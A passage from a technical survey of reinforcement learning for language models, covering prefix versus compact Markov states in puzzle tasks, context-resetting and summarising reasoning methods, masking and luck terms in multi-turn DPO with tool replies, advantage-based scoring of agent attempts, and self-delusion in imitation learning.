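A small number of changed tokens therefore doesn't imply that tuning is shallow. Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest that an untuned model can often continue a good answer once somebody else has started it, but not that it would have started that way itself. Akgül and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning selects among existing solutions without teaching new capabilities needs the same caution, because a base model can give each token in a solution a plausible probability and still almost never produce the whole sequence. If a solution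 needs 38 specific choices and the base model gives each a probability of 0.2, it makes all of them about once in 4 × 10²⁶ attempts. This isn't the base model's chance of success, since other routes may also lead to the right answer.

Successful training should also produce sparse changes. At the optimum with a KL penalty, a token's log-ratio is its advantage divided by β, so the optimal policy leaves a distribution unchanged wherever all the tokens have equally good prospects. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely affect the chance of success, so changes would be worthwhile at few positions.

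Real training only approximates that optimum, so the size of a change remains an unreliable measure of its effect. For example, when likelihood displacement moves probability from "Yes" to the same word with a leading space, the divergence is huge, but no reader would notice it. Small changes can also have an effect. Zhang and colleagues' mixture sampled from the base model wherever the two models' top tokens agreed. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the tuned model solved 61.4%. This suggests that the tuned model had lost useful variety at positions that would count as unchanged if judged by token rank.

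Meng and colleagues also gave extra weight in training to the tokens whose distributions had recently changed most, and average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. They take this as support for the idea that a few tokens drive the improvement. But giving extra weight to the tokens that had changed least raised accuracy to 44.9%, so the experiment doesn't show that the most changed tokens should get more weight.

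## When is the full prefix a poor choice of state?

The full prefix satisfies the Markov condition because it contains all the earlier text. A complete history satisfies this condition in any process, so satisfying it is not evidence that the prefix is a good state to learn from.

A good state also omits details of the history that don't affect future outcomes. Histories that differ only in those details then share a state, so what a policy learns after one also applies after the others. The full prefix makes every distinct history a separate state. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ such states for prefixes of 100 tokens.

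Suppose a Sudoku puzzle has ten empty cells and a program fills them correctly, one per move. It can pass through only 1,024 different boards, but through nearly 10 million different histories, because the cells can be filled in any order. The remaining problem depends only on the current board. A table with one row per history would have to learn what to do next separately for every order that leads to the same board. A neural network can apply what it learns from one history to others, since similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, but it first has to learn which differences between histories don't matter.

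In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) argue that using the full prefix as the state causes the apparent ceiling on what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model, although the general evidence for such a ceiling is disputed.

### The combination lock

Yuan and Xie's simplest test is a lock with ten positions in a row and two possible actions at each. The right action moves the agent one position forward, and the wrong one returns it to the start. The agent loses 1 point for every step except the one that reaches the goal. Yuan and Xie trained two small networks with deep Q-learning, which fits a network to estimate Q-values and picks the action with the highest estimate. One network received the current position as input, and the other received the list of all actions so far. The network given the position learned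 the combination within 30,000 steps, while the network given the history still couldn't reach the goal after 800,000.

If the network's input is the lock's position, it can take only ten values, and a mistake returns the network to an input it has already received. If the input is the list of actions so far, it gets longer with every action. The lock is at the start after either one or two wrong actions, but the network receives a different list in each case. To work out the position from the list, the network would have to count the correct actions since the last mistake, which it can do only if it has already learned the combination.

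The lock is an extreme case because the networks used on it had no pretraining, whereas a language model has had extensive training in picking out the relevant parts of a long text.

### Three ways to describe a puzzle

Yuan and Xie therefore repeated the comparison with two language models and three puzzles. Besides Sudoku, they used Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs between some cells. The model wrote one move at a time, and its prompt contained the starting board and all moves so far, every board and move so far, or only the current board. They trained a separate model for each puzzle and each kind of prompt, first with a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average success rate over 128 attempts at each of 100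 test puzzles.

| Prompt | Sudoku, Qwen3-4B | Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B | Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Futoshiki, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| All boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

All three prompts are Markov states, because the starting board and the moves together determine the current board. They differ in how much work the model has to do to compute the current board, and in whether histories that lead to the same board produce the same prompt. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, adding the boards to the history raised the success rate by 55 points, and then removing the history raised it by another 19. So most of that gain came from the model no longer having to track the board, and a smaller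 part from merging equivalent histories. For Qwen2.5-3B on the same puzzle, the two steps added 43 and 46 points.

The board-only models also did better on puzzles harder than those used in training. Qwen3-4B solved 31.6% of these Sokoban puzzles and 42.6% of these Futoshiki puzzles when given the current board, and none when given the list of moves.

Yuan and Xie also fine-tuned the models on many more worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B then solved 57.9% of Futoshiki puzzles from the list of moves, compared with 0.1% after reinforcement learning. The network could evidently represent a good policy with that prompt, but reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end didn't find it. On Sokoban, this larger supervised training reached only 2.2% with the list of moves and 56.2% with the current board, which suggests that tracking boxes and walls from a list of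 moves is hard in itself. With supervised training alone, models given both the history and the current board did about as well as those given only the board. Merging histories therefore seems to matter mainly when a model has to discover solutions by trial and error.

Yuan and Xie also tested which parts of the prompt the Qwen3-4B models with full histories relied on. Without the current board, the models solved almost no puzzles. With only the current board, they solved 39.2% of Sudoku, 3.1% of Sokoban and 26.6% of Futoshiki puzzles, compared with 89.1%, 58.2% and 44.2% with the complete prompt. Yuan and Xie conclude that the models relied mainly on the current board. The Sokoban result doesn't fit that conclusion well, since the models lost nearly all their accuracy there without the history. The shortened prompts were also unlike anything in the models' training, so the unfamiliar format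 may have caused some of the decline.

### Training with the true advantages

A model trained with GRPO can fail because it rarely finds a solution, because the single reward credits the wrong moves, or because it doesn't generalise to new positions. Yuan and Xie tried to isolate the generalisation problem. They wrote programs that compute each move's advantage under the optimal policy, and used these values in place of GRPO's single advantage for the whole attempt. They also skipped the supervised stage and used easier Sokoban puzzles, because the original ones were too hard for the untuned models.

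| Prompt | Sudoku, Qwen3-4B | Easier Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B | Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | Easier Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Futoshiki, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and moves | 90.8 | 18.2 | 54.8 | 28.9 | 0.2 | 44.1 |
| All boards and moves | 94.0 | 19.8 | 51.6 | 84.8 | 0.2 | 51.9 |
| Current board only | 97.8 | 33.0 | 64.8 | 83.4 | 94.2 | 54.2 |

Even when every move got the right credit, models given the current board beat models given the list of moves in all six comparisons. But on Futoshiki with Qwen3-4B, the difference shrank from 75 points to 10. The original failure there probably came mostly from not finding solutions and not crediting the right moves, which better advantages can fix without changing the state. With Qwen2.5-3B, large differences remained on Sudoku and Sokoban. On Sokoban, the model given all boards and moves solved almost nothing,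 although its prompt included the current board. Either the extra text hurt performance or the model never began to learn in that training run.

The test doesn't completely isolate generalisation. Each model still chose its own moves during training, so a model that played badly also trained on worse positions.

### What the performance bounds compare

Yuan and Xie support the experiments with two bounds on how far training can end up from the best policy. Let H be the number of moves, and let the gap be the best possible expected reward minus that of the best policy found during training. For a policy that uses the full history of moves,

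gap ≤ H × ε_opt + H × C × ε_stat

and for a policy that uses a predicted current state,

gap ≤ H × ε_opt + H × C′ × ε_stat + 2H³ × ε_P

Here ε_opt measures how imperfectly the updates exploit the estimated advantages, ε_stat is the typical error in those estimates, and ε_P is the probability that the predicted next state is wrong. C and C′ measure how rarely the training policy does what the best policy does. C compares the two policies' probabilities of whole histories, while C′ compares their probabilities of reaching a given state at a given step and taking a given action there. If the best policy always does something that the training policy does with probability p, the coefficient is 1/√p.

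A corridor has ten positions with two actions at each. Both actions lead forward, but only one earns a point. A policy that chooses at random makes all ten correct choices with probability 1/1,024, so C is 32. At any single position it chooses correctly half the time, so C′ is about 1.4. Doubling the corridor's length raises C to 1,024 and leaves C′ unchanged. This is the exponential saving that Yuan and Xie claim for Markov states.

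Compact states reduce the coefficient only when good and bad histories can reach the same state at the same step. The combination lock, which Yuan and Xie use to illustrate the bounds, doesn't show this saving. A single mistake sends the lock back to the start, so only one history leads to the tenth position at the tenth step. The random policy gets there and then acts correctly with probability 1/1,024, whether one counts histories or positions, and both C and C′ are 32. The coefficient therefore doesn't explain the position network's advantage, which most likely comes from smaller errors in its estimates, since it has only ten inputs to learn about. Both bounds take the size of those errors as given.

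Because of its last term, the second bound is useful only when ε_P is very small. Each move earns at most one point, so the gap can't exceed H, and the bound guarantees nothing once ε_P exceeds 1/(2H²). This threshold is one wrong prediction in 200 for ten moves, and one in 20,000 for 100 moves. Both formulas are upper bounds, so a larger bound for histories doesn't prove that learning from them must go worse.

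### A board that the model could have written itself

In the puzzle experiments, Yuan and Xie required the models to answer with only a move because Qwen3-4B, when allowed to reason in text first, worked out future boards and tried to solve the whole puzzle at once. A model that reasons can thus write the current state into its own prefix, which removes much of the work of reconstructing that state from a list of moves. The 2.3% result on Sokoban is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length.

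The puzzles are also unusually well suited to compact states because the board shows everything relevant. During training, the true rules determined the board after each move. During testing, a second language model, fine-tuned for this task, predicted it. For other tasks, someone has to decide what belongs in the state. Yuan and Xie suggest the current files and error logs for programming, the results established so far for a proof, and the latest draft for writing, but they didn't test these. A list of established results leaves out failed approaches, so the model may try them again. In a conversation, relevant facts about the user may never have appeared in the text.

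### Resetting the context at fixed intervals

Using the full prefix also requires a lot of computation when reasoning is long. A transformer compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual state satisfies the Markov property but has no size limit. Its method, Delethink, sets a limit by changing the transition. Within a chunk of up to 8,000 tokens, each new token is appended as usual. When the chunk is full, a program deletes the context and builds a new prompt from the original question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens. The model then writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the process repeats until the model stops or reaches a maximum number of chunks. Five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000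 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

The policy gradient stays the same, except that each token's probability depends on the shortened text before it. Delethink gives every token in every chunk the same GRPO advantage, based on the final answer. Training therefore makes useful notes near the end of a chunk more likely if they help later chunks reach a correct answer more often, even though nobody tells the model what to write there.

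For 24,000 tokens of reasoning, the full prefix requires about 288 million comparisons between tokens, while Delethink's five chunks require 160 million. For 96,000 tokens, the full prefix requires 4.6 billion and Delethink 0.74 billion. The saving is smaller in practice because the model must reprocess the carried-over tokens in each new chunk. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that Aghajohari and colleagues trained, R1-Distill, the two methods need the same amount of arithmetic at about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, Delethink needs one-seventeenth as much as the full prefix.

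With a limit of 24,000 tokens, one training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 249 with the full prefix. Delethink generated text faster but updated the network slightly more slowly. For reasoning that averages about 96,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months on one Nvidia H100 processor with Delethink and 27 months with the full prefix. They extrapolated these figures from the time for a single step and couldn't afford to train the full-prefix version at that length.

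The shorter state didn't reduce accuracy. After 1,000 steps of training on maths problems, Delethink scored higher than the full-prefix version on three maths competitions, and about the same or slightly higher on science questions and programming. When the trained models were allowed to reason beyond 24,000 tokens, the full-prefix version stopped improving, while Delethink kept improving up to 128,000. One likely reason is that Delethink never gives the network much more than 8,000 tokens at once, so even in a longer run the network's inputs stay within the lengths it was trained on. With a limit of 96,000 tokens and 150 more training steps, the model solved 49% of AIME 2024 problems, using 36,000 tokens on average.

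Aghajohari and colleagues also found that existing reasoning models, with up to 120 billion parameters, could often continue from a truncated context without being trained to do so. They suggest that models learned this from human reasoning, in which people tend to restate the results they still need.

Delethink saves computation by limiting the state, but it does little to merge equivalent histories. Two lines of reasoning that prove the same result in different words still leave different carryovers, and a text of 4,000 tokens almost never recurs. A limited state is therefore not necessarily compact in Yuan and Xie's sense.

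### What a short carryover can lose

According to Yuan and Xie, any two histories with the same shortened state must lead to the same distribution of next states and rewards after every action. Shortening a text doesn't ensure this. Suppose a model proves early on that a number is even, and the proof then drops out of the context. If the right continuation depends on whether the number is even, and even and odd are equally likely given the remaining text, a policy that would have succeeded every time now has to guess and succeeds half the time. It can avoid this loss only by proving the fact again, which uses more tokens.

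Delethink's state doesn't meet the Markov condition even for its own procedure, because the prompt omits the chunk number. The same text can appear in the second of five chunks and in the last, where the model must finish to get any reward. Adding the chunk number to the prompt would fix this.

Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a task where deleting text should lower accuracy, because the solver has to remember the words it has already entered. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without training them for resets. Accuracy was roughly the same as with the full prefix on 7 × 7 grids but lower on 14 × 14 grids, though the models still solved some of the larger puzzles. Training might have taught the models to copy the grid into the end of each chunk, but the researchers didn't try this, and a large enough grid wouldn't fit there.

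How many tokens to carry from one chunk to the next depends on the model and the task. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did about equally well whether they kept 1,000 or 7,000 tokens, while the Qwen3 model did better on competition maths and programming when it kept more. Keeping more leaves less room for new text, so the same total amount of reasoning took 37 chunks when the model kept 7,000 tokens and 10 when it kept 4,000. With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the untrained R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget.

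Deleting text also allows states to recur. A model that ends two chunks with the same text returns to the same state and can loop, which can't happen with a full prefix. Because different histories can now lead to the same state, a developer can't always divide a score for the whole text into rewards for single steps.

### When the model writes the state

Delethink keeps the most recent tokens regardless of their content. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose what to keep. In each round, the prompt contains the question and the latest summary. The model reasons for as long as it chooses, then writes either a new summary or the final answer. A new summary replaces the old one, and the program deletes all other reasoning.

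Yan and colleagues first taught the model the format using examples, which they made by splitting recorded solutions into segments of up to about 6,000 tokens and having another language model summarise each in at most 1,000. They then trained with GRPO, allowing up to five rounds per attempt and giving all tokens in all rounds of an attempt the same advantage. In one version, a correct answer always earned 1. In another, it earned 1 − ((n − 1)/5)², where n is the number of rounds, which gives 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. Wrong answers earned nothing, so giving up early was not rewarded.

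The table shows results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Tokens and seconds are averages per problem over these three tests and MATH-500.

| State and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prefix, before reinforcement learning | 26.7 | 24.5 | 29.4 | 12,100 | 111 |
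| Full prefix, after | 38.8 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 14,450 | 149 |
| Summaries, before reinforcement learning | 29.5 | 27.9 | 32.3 | 14,240 | 78 |
| Summaries, after | 50.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 20,020 | 100 |
| Summaries, after, with fewer rounds rewarded | 44.0 | 32.9 | 35.5 | 10,660 | 48 |

After reinforcement learning, the model with summaries wrote about 39% more tokens than the full-prefix model but took a third less time, because each token had less text before it. Some of its higher accuracy may come from the extra reasoning rather than the summaries. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy over the four tests was only 1.6 points higher with summaries, but the model took half as long.

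A summary receives no reward of its own, so the Q-values of its tokens depend entirely on how well the model can continue from it. Suppose that good and poor summaries are equally likely, and that the model solves the problem 70% of the time after a good one and 30% after a poor one. The value before the summary is then 0.5, and the advantages of the two summaries are 0.2 and −0.2. GRPO doesn't compute these values. It reinforces a poor summary in the 30% of cases where the attempt succeeds anyway, and discourages a good one in the 30% where the attempt fails. These errors cancel on average, as they do for any other token. Sampling several continuations, as VinePPO does, would measure a summary's value more directly, and would take relatively little compute here because the new context is short.

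Two tests show that reinforcement learning changed the model's summaries. In the first, Yan and colleagues replaced the model's summaries with ones written by the language model that had produced its training examples. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. The same reversal occurred on two other competitions. In the second test, they made the model summarise after every 5,000 tokens. This lowered AIME 2024 accuracy by 1 point before reinforcement learning and 2.5 points after it, so the model had apparently also learned something about when to stop and summarise.

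Yan and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write more effective summaries. But the same network writes and reads the summaries, so training may have adapted its writing and reading to each other without making the summaries more informative in general. When the original R1-Distill model continued from the trained model's summaries, it did worse than the trained model. Yan and colleagues argue that the trained model is better at continuing from summaries, but the gap could also arise because the summaries suit the trained model in particular.

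Yang and colleagues describe the full token sequence as a reasonable default rather than a constraint, and list two more ways to shrink it. PENCIL lets the model erase intermediate steps once it has used them. COCONUT replaces some of the reasoning tokens with continuous vectors, which can each hold more information than a token, although researchers have tested such methods only on models of moderate size. COCONUT also departs further from the description of a language model as a policy over tokens, because the model samples no tokens while it passes vectors to itself. Those steps therefore have no token probabilities from which to compute a policy gradient, an importance ratio or a KL penalty.

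## What changes when users and tools write part of the text?

So far, every token after the prompt has come from the model, so each choice led to one known prefix. An assistant that searches a database or talks to a customer also receives tokens it didn't choose. After the model writes some reasoning and a command and ends its turn, a program appends the reply to the prefix. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a small change to the MDP, in which the token that ends a turn leads to a random prefix, while any other token still leads to one known prefix.

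### Facts outside the prefix

Replies from users and tools are unpredictable partly because the text leaves out facts about the world. Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to refund a ticket. The airline's database records whether the ticket is refundable, but the conversation doesn't mention it. Two customers can therefore produce the same prefix even though only one is entitled to a refund. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a problem partially observable, because the policy has access only to a history of observations, not to the true state of the world.

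The history can still serve as the state, because all the text so far determines a probability distribution over the next reply, averaged over the hidden facts. Values and Q-values average over those facts too. If 60% of such tickets are refundable and the correct decision scores 1, an immediate refund has a Q-value of 0.6 and an immediate refusal 0.4. Looking up the ticket first has a Q-value of 1, provided the model then acts on the reply. The lookup earns no reward itself, but its reply distinguishes refundable tickets from non-refundable ones that had the same prefix.

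### Why training skips the received tokens

As with a robot's transitions, the probabilities of the replies don't depend on the network's parameters, so they add nothing to the policy gradient.

Developers have to write training code that distinguishes the tokens the model generated from those it received, because the network assigns a probability to every token in the text, including those that a tool wrote. If the code summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens, it would treat the tool's output as the model's choice and, after a successful attempt, train the model to predict that output. Developers therefore mask the received tokens. The network still reads them as part of the prefix, but the loss and the KL penalty exclude them.

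In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of masking on models that solve maths problems with a Python interpreter in up to six turns. In each of three rounds, they sampled 30 fresh attempts per problem, paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The table shows accuracy before this training, after DPO on the whole text, and after their multi-turn version of DPO, which masks the interpreter's messages.

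| Model | GSM8K: before | Whole text | Masked | MATH: before | Whole text | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 77.5 | 81.7 | 83.9 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1-7B | 77.3 | 79.1 | 81.5 | 46.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84.1 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 51.0 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

Masking helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. It also helped in all eight with KTO, a loss for training on single responses labelled good or bad, though only by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that badly written code can produce long, strange error messages, and that learning to predict them harms the model's reasoning.

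The choice of reference model mattered more. The masked results come from runs that replaced the reference with the latest model before each new round. With the original reference kept throughout, Gemma-1.1-7B reached only 79.9% accuracy on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH.

### The luck that doesn't cancel

Masking removes the received tokens from the loss but not their effect on the score. With random replies, the Q-value of a token that ends a turn is an average over the prefixes that might follow:

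Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the prefix after the reply. The optimal policy has the same form as before. But the DPO derivation depended on the values of intermediate prefixes cancelling along a response, and now the value that enters at each reply is the expected one, while the value that leaves is the one actually reached. Xiong and colleagues redo the sum and get

total reward = V(x) + Σ β log [π*(a | s) / ρ(a | s)] + Σ (V(s′) − E[V(s′)])

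The first sum runs over the model's own tokens and the second over the outside replies. Each term in the second sum is the value of the prefix reached after a reply minus the value expected, so it measures the luck of that reply. When two responses to the same prompt are compared, V(x) cancels but the luck terms don't, because each conversation received its own replies.

Suppose a model can either search for an answer or guess, and the reference model does each half the time. The search tool works half the time. A search gets a reward of 4 if the tool works and 0 if it fails, while a guess always gets 1. The model has no other choices to make. With β = 1, searching has a Q-value of 2 and guessing has a Q-value of 1, so the optimal policy searches with probability 0.73. The table splits each total reward into the three parts of the formula.

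| Response | Total reward | V(x) | Log-ratio at the optimum | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, tool works | 4 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Search, tool fails | 0 | 1.62 | 0.38 | −2 |
| Guess | 1 | 1.62 | −0.62 | 0 |

If people compare finished responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer a search to a guess 95% of the time when the tool worked and 27% when it failed, or 61% on average. DPO fits that average, so the trained policy searches with probability 0.61. More labels wouldn't remove this bias.

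The bias can also reverse the ranking. If the tool works only 30% of the time but a successful search earns a reward of 5, searching still has a higher average reward than guessing (1.5 against 1). But searching wins only 48% of comparisons, so DPO would make it less likely than guessing.

The formula for whole responses errs in the opposite direction. It multiplies the probability of each of the three outcomes by the exponential of its reward, which would make the model search 91% of the time. That figure depends on raising the tool's success rate from 50% to 98%, which the policy can't do.

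Luck terms from different replies are uncorrelated, so the typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of replies. Ten replies that each add or subtract 2 typically shift the total by about 6, while the Q-values of searching and guessing differ by only 1.

The multi-turn loss is therefore exact only when replies are deterministic. Xiong and colleagues argue that replies are deterministic in their maths problems, since the same code gives the same output even if the model can't predict it. A human user may respond differently to the same message. For such cases they suggest training a value network and subtracting an estimate of the effect of chance from each comparison. They didn't test this, and they note that it would make DPO less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning.

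The policy gradient doesn't need this correction. It averages scores over the model's own attempts, including the replies the model received, so it credits searching with its average reward of 2. Chance variation in the replies makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

### Scoring decisions instead of outcomes

In the table, the log-ratio for searching is 0.38 whether or not the tool works. Oh and colleagues build on this property. They show that when replies are random, the reward cannot be recovered from the probabilities of the tuned and reference models alone. But β log [π*(a | s) / ρ(a | s)] is still exactly the advantage, because the Q-value already averages over the replies. They call the log-ratio the progress advantage and use it to score the steps of agents, models that carry out tasks over many turns with tools.

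This score, the progress advantage, is easier to compute than the alternatives because it only requires running two existing models over the text. To measure a prefix's value by sampling several continuations, a developer has to return the outside world to the same state before each one, which is impossible once an agent has sent an email.

Oh and colleagues had two models attempt each task eight times and used the score to pick one attempt. The table compares the success rate of the chosen attempts with the success rate when the model always writes the most likely token, and with the share of tasks that at least one of the eight attempts solved.

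| Benchmark | Gemma4-4B: likeliest tokens | Chosen by score | Any of eight | Qwen3.5-9B: likeliest tokens | Chosen by score | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (BFCLv4) | 19.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| Shopping (WebShop) | 32.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| Office tasks (AgentDojo) | 48.5 | 43.3 | 48.5 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline service (τ²-bench) | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

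The score helped a lot with shopping and airline service, but on the other two it was no better than a single attempt using the most likely token at each step. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so a 14-point gain is seven tasks. The researchers also chose the best way to combine token scores for each task, although they report that one fixed rule still beat the other scoring methods.

They also tested whether the score could predict which attempts at customer service tasks had succeeded. It did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge in four of eight comparisons, but in the retail tasks the judge did far better for three of the four models.

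Advantage is an odd score for picking among finished attempts because it deliberately excludes luck, while a developer wants an attempt that succeeded, even by luck. In a controlled experiment that fits this reasoning, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two puzzles and used an advantage score to pick one of 128 attempts from each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, where every move has a certain result, picking by this score always gave a successful attempt. In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time, it did better than a random pick but stayed far below the best possible result.

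The score achieved its perfect result in the Sokoban test only when the reference was the exact model from which reinforcement learning had started. With the publicly available base model as the reference, it beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models, so the tests on public models had to use whatever earlier version was available. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify whether the public models are close to the optimum that the theorem assumes.

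### Few tokens reach the outside world

Most of what an agent writes stays in its own prefix, and the environment never reads it. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated the reasoning in each turn from the command sent to the environment. In four environments, commands made up between 2.6% and 15.3% of the tokens. GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so most of the gradient comes from the reasoning.

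To find where the useful signal lies, He and colleagues sampled several Sokoban attempts per prompt and measured how much the rewards varied. They compared this variation with the energy of the tokens under a frozen copy of the original model. The energy is the negative log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and they interpreted high energy as uncertainty. Its correlation with reward variation was 0.54 for command tokens and about zero for reasoning tokens.

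The reasoning may still affect the reward by determining which command the model writes. The correlation is across prompts, so it doesn't measure the effects of individual tokens. Energy is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, since adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities.

The training results are better evidence. ActFocus, a method from He and colleagues, reduces the weight of reasoning tokens in the loss and increases the weight of command tokens with high energy. With PPO, it raised the final success rate in all eight combinations of environment and model size. The gains ranged from 10.4 points on FrozenLake to 65.2 on Sudoku, where a model with half a billion parameters went from 16.2% to 81.4%. With GRPO, the average gain was about twice as large, and ActFocus reduced the late drops in performance seen with equal weights.

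A further test on WebShop measured how much each part contributed. With equal weights, 22.7% of attempts ended with the right purchase. Reducing only the weight of reasoning raised this to 29.7%, and adding the energy weights raised it to as much as 39.8%. When the energy weights were too strong, it fell to 25.4%. Training collapsed when the reasoning tokens were removed from the loss entirely, so they needed some credit.

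If every prefix had its own logits, changing these weights would affect only how fast the model learns at each prefix, and the best policy would stay the same as long as the weights were positive. When prefixes share parameters, thousands of noisy updates from the reasoning can disturb what the network has learned about commands. That could explain why the weights matter so much, though the experiments don't test it directly.

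Other methods assign credit by turn, including three described by He et al. CARL concentrates training on turns where the policy has high entropy. GiGPO finds situations that recur across attempts, such as the same web page, and compares what the model did there, even though the full prefixes differ. iStar learns a reward for each step from preferences between whole attempts, so luck could bias its rewards where replies are random.

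### When a model's own tokens look like evidence

The airline example treated the history as a valid state because the policy had no information beyond the prefix. The people who wrote the training text often knew more, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead a model that learns by imitation.

In the smallest example given by Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

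The error lies in how the model updates its probabilities. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the choice and o the result. For somebody watching the expert, the probability of θ is proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is included because the expert's choice is evidence about θ. When the model makes the choice without knowing θ, that factor must be removed. Ortega and colleagues describe this as treating the choice as an intervention rather than an observation.

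A longer example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first and loses. Without the middle factor, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to 8%, as it should. With it, the probability rises to 33%, because the choice multiplies the odds by 6 and the loss divides them by only 3. Each further loss on the same machine doubles the odds again. In three sample runs of 20 plays each, the imitating model settled on a wrong machine twice. With the corrected formula, all three runs moved towards the best machine.

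*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author. The model outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, and the name becomes part of the prefix. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the most probable continuation treats Maxwell as the author. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the prediction is correct for human-written text. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is small when the rest of the prefix already reveals the hidden fact.

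### What training on interaction corrects

Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden fact. The model makes its own choice and continues from there, while the expert reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss trains the model towards the expert's choice. Recordings alone aren't enough, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's choice.

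Douglas and colleagues show that training the model on its own attempts can also remove the error, without an expert. When the model picks boxes at random, half its attempts end with a frog, so a model trained on these attempts learns that its choice gives no information about where the prize is. They name RLHF as one of the methods that may work partly for this reason.

The same training corrects a related fault, in which a model chooses as if someone less competent will make its later decisions. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Among random players who win, only a third started with a diamond, because most players who start with a diamond pick a heart later and lose. A model that imitates these winners therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time,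 even though it would always go on to pick the other two diamonds. Training it again on its own winning games raises the share to a half, and another round of training raises it to two thirds. Each round of training is equivalent to requiring the hypothetical judge to accept the response one more time, which amounts to lowering β.

These corrections depend on feedback from outside the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data without such feedback only confirms its errors. Reinforcement learning also provides no signal for correcting an error that doesn't affect the score. If nobody checks the author's name, an answer about Maxwell gets the same score as a correct one.

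### Tokens that change only the prefix

A lookup can bring new information into the prefix, but reasoning can't, so it isn't obvious why reinforcement learning should make models reason more. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study this with a "thought MDP", in which the policy receives both an environment state and a thought state as input. Environment actions change the environment state and can earn rewards, while thought actions change only the thought state. In a language model, the thought tokens are those that don't affect how anyone evaluates the response, such as text inside a marked reasoning block.

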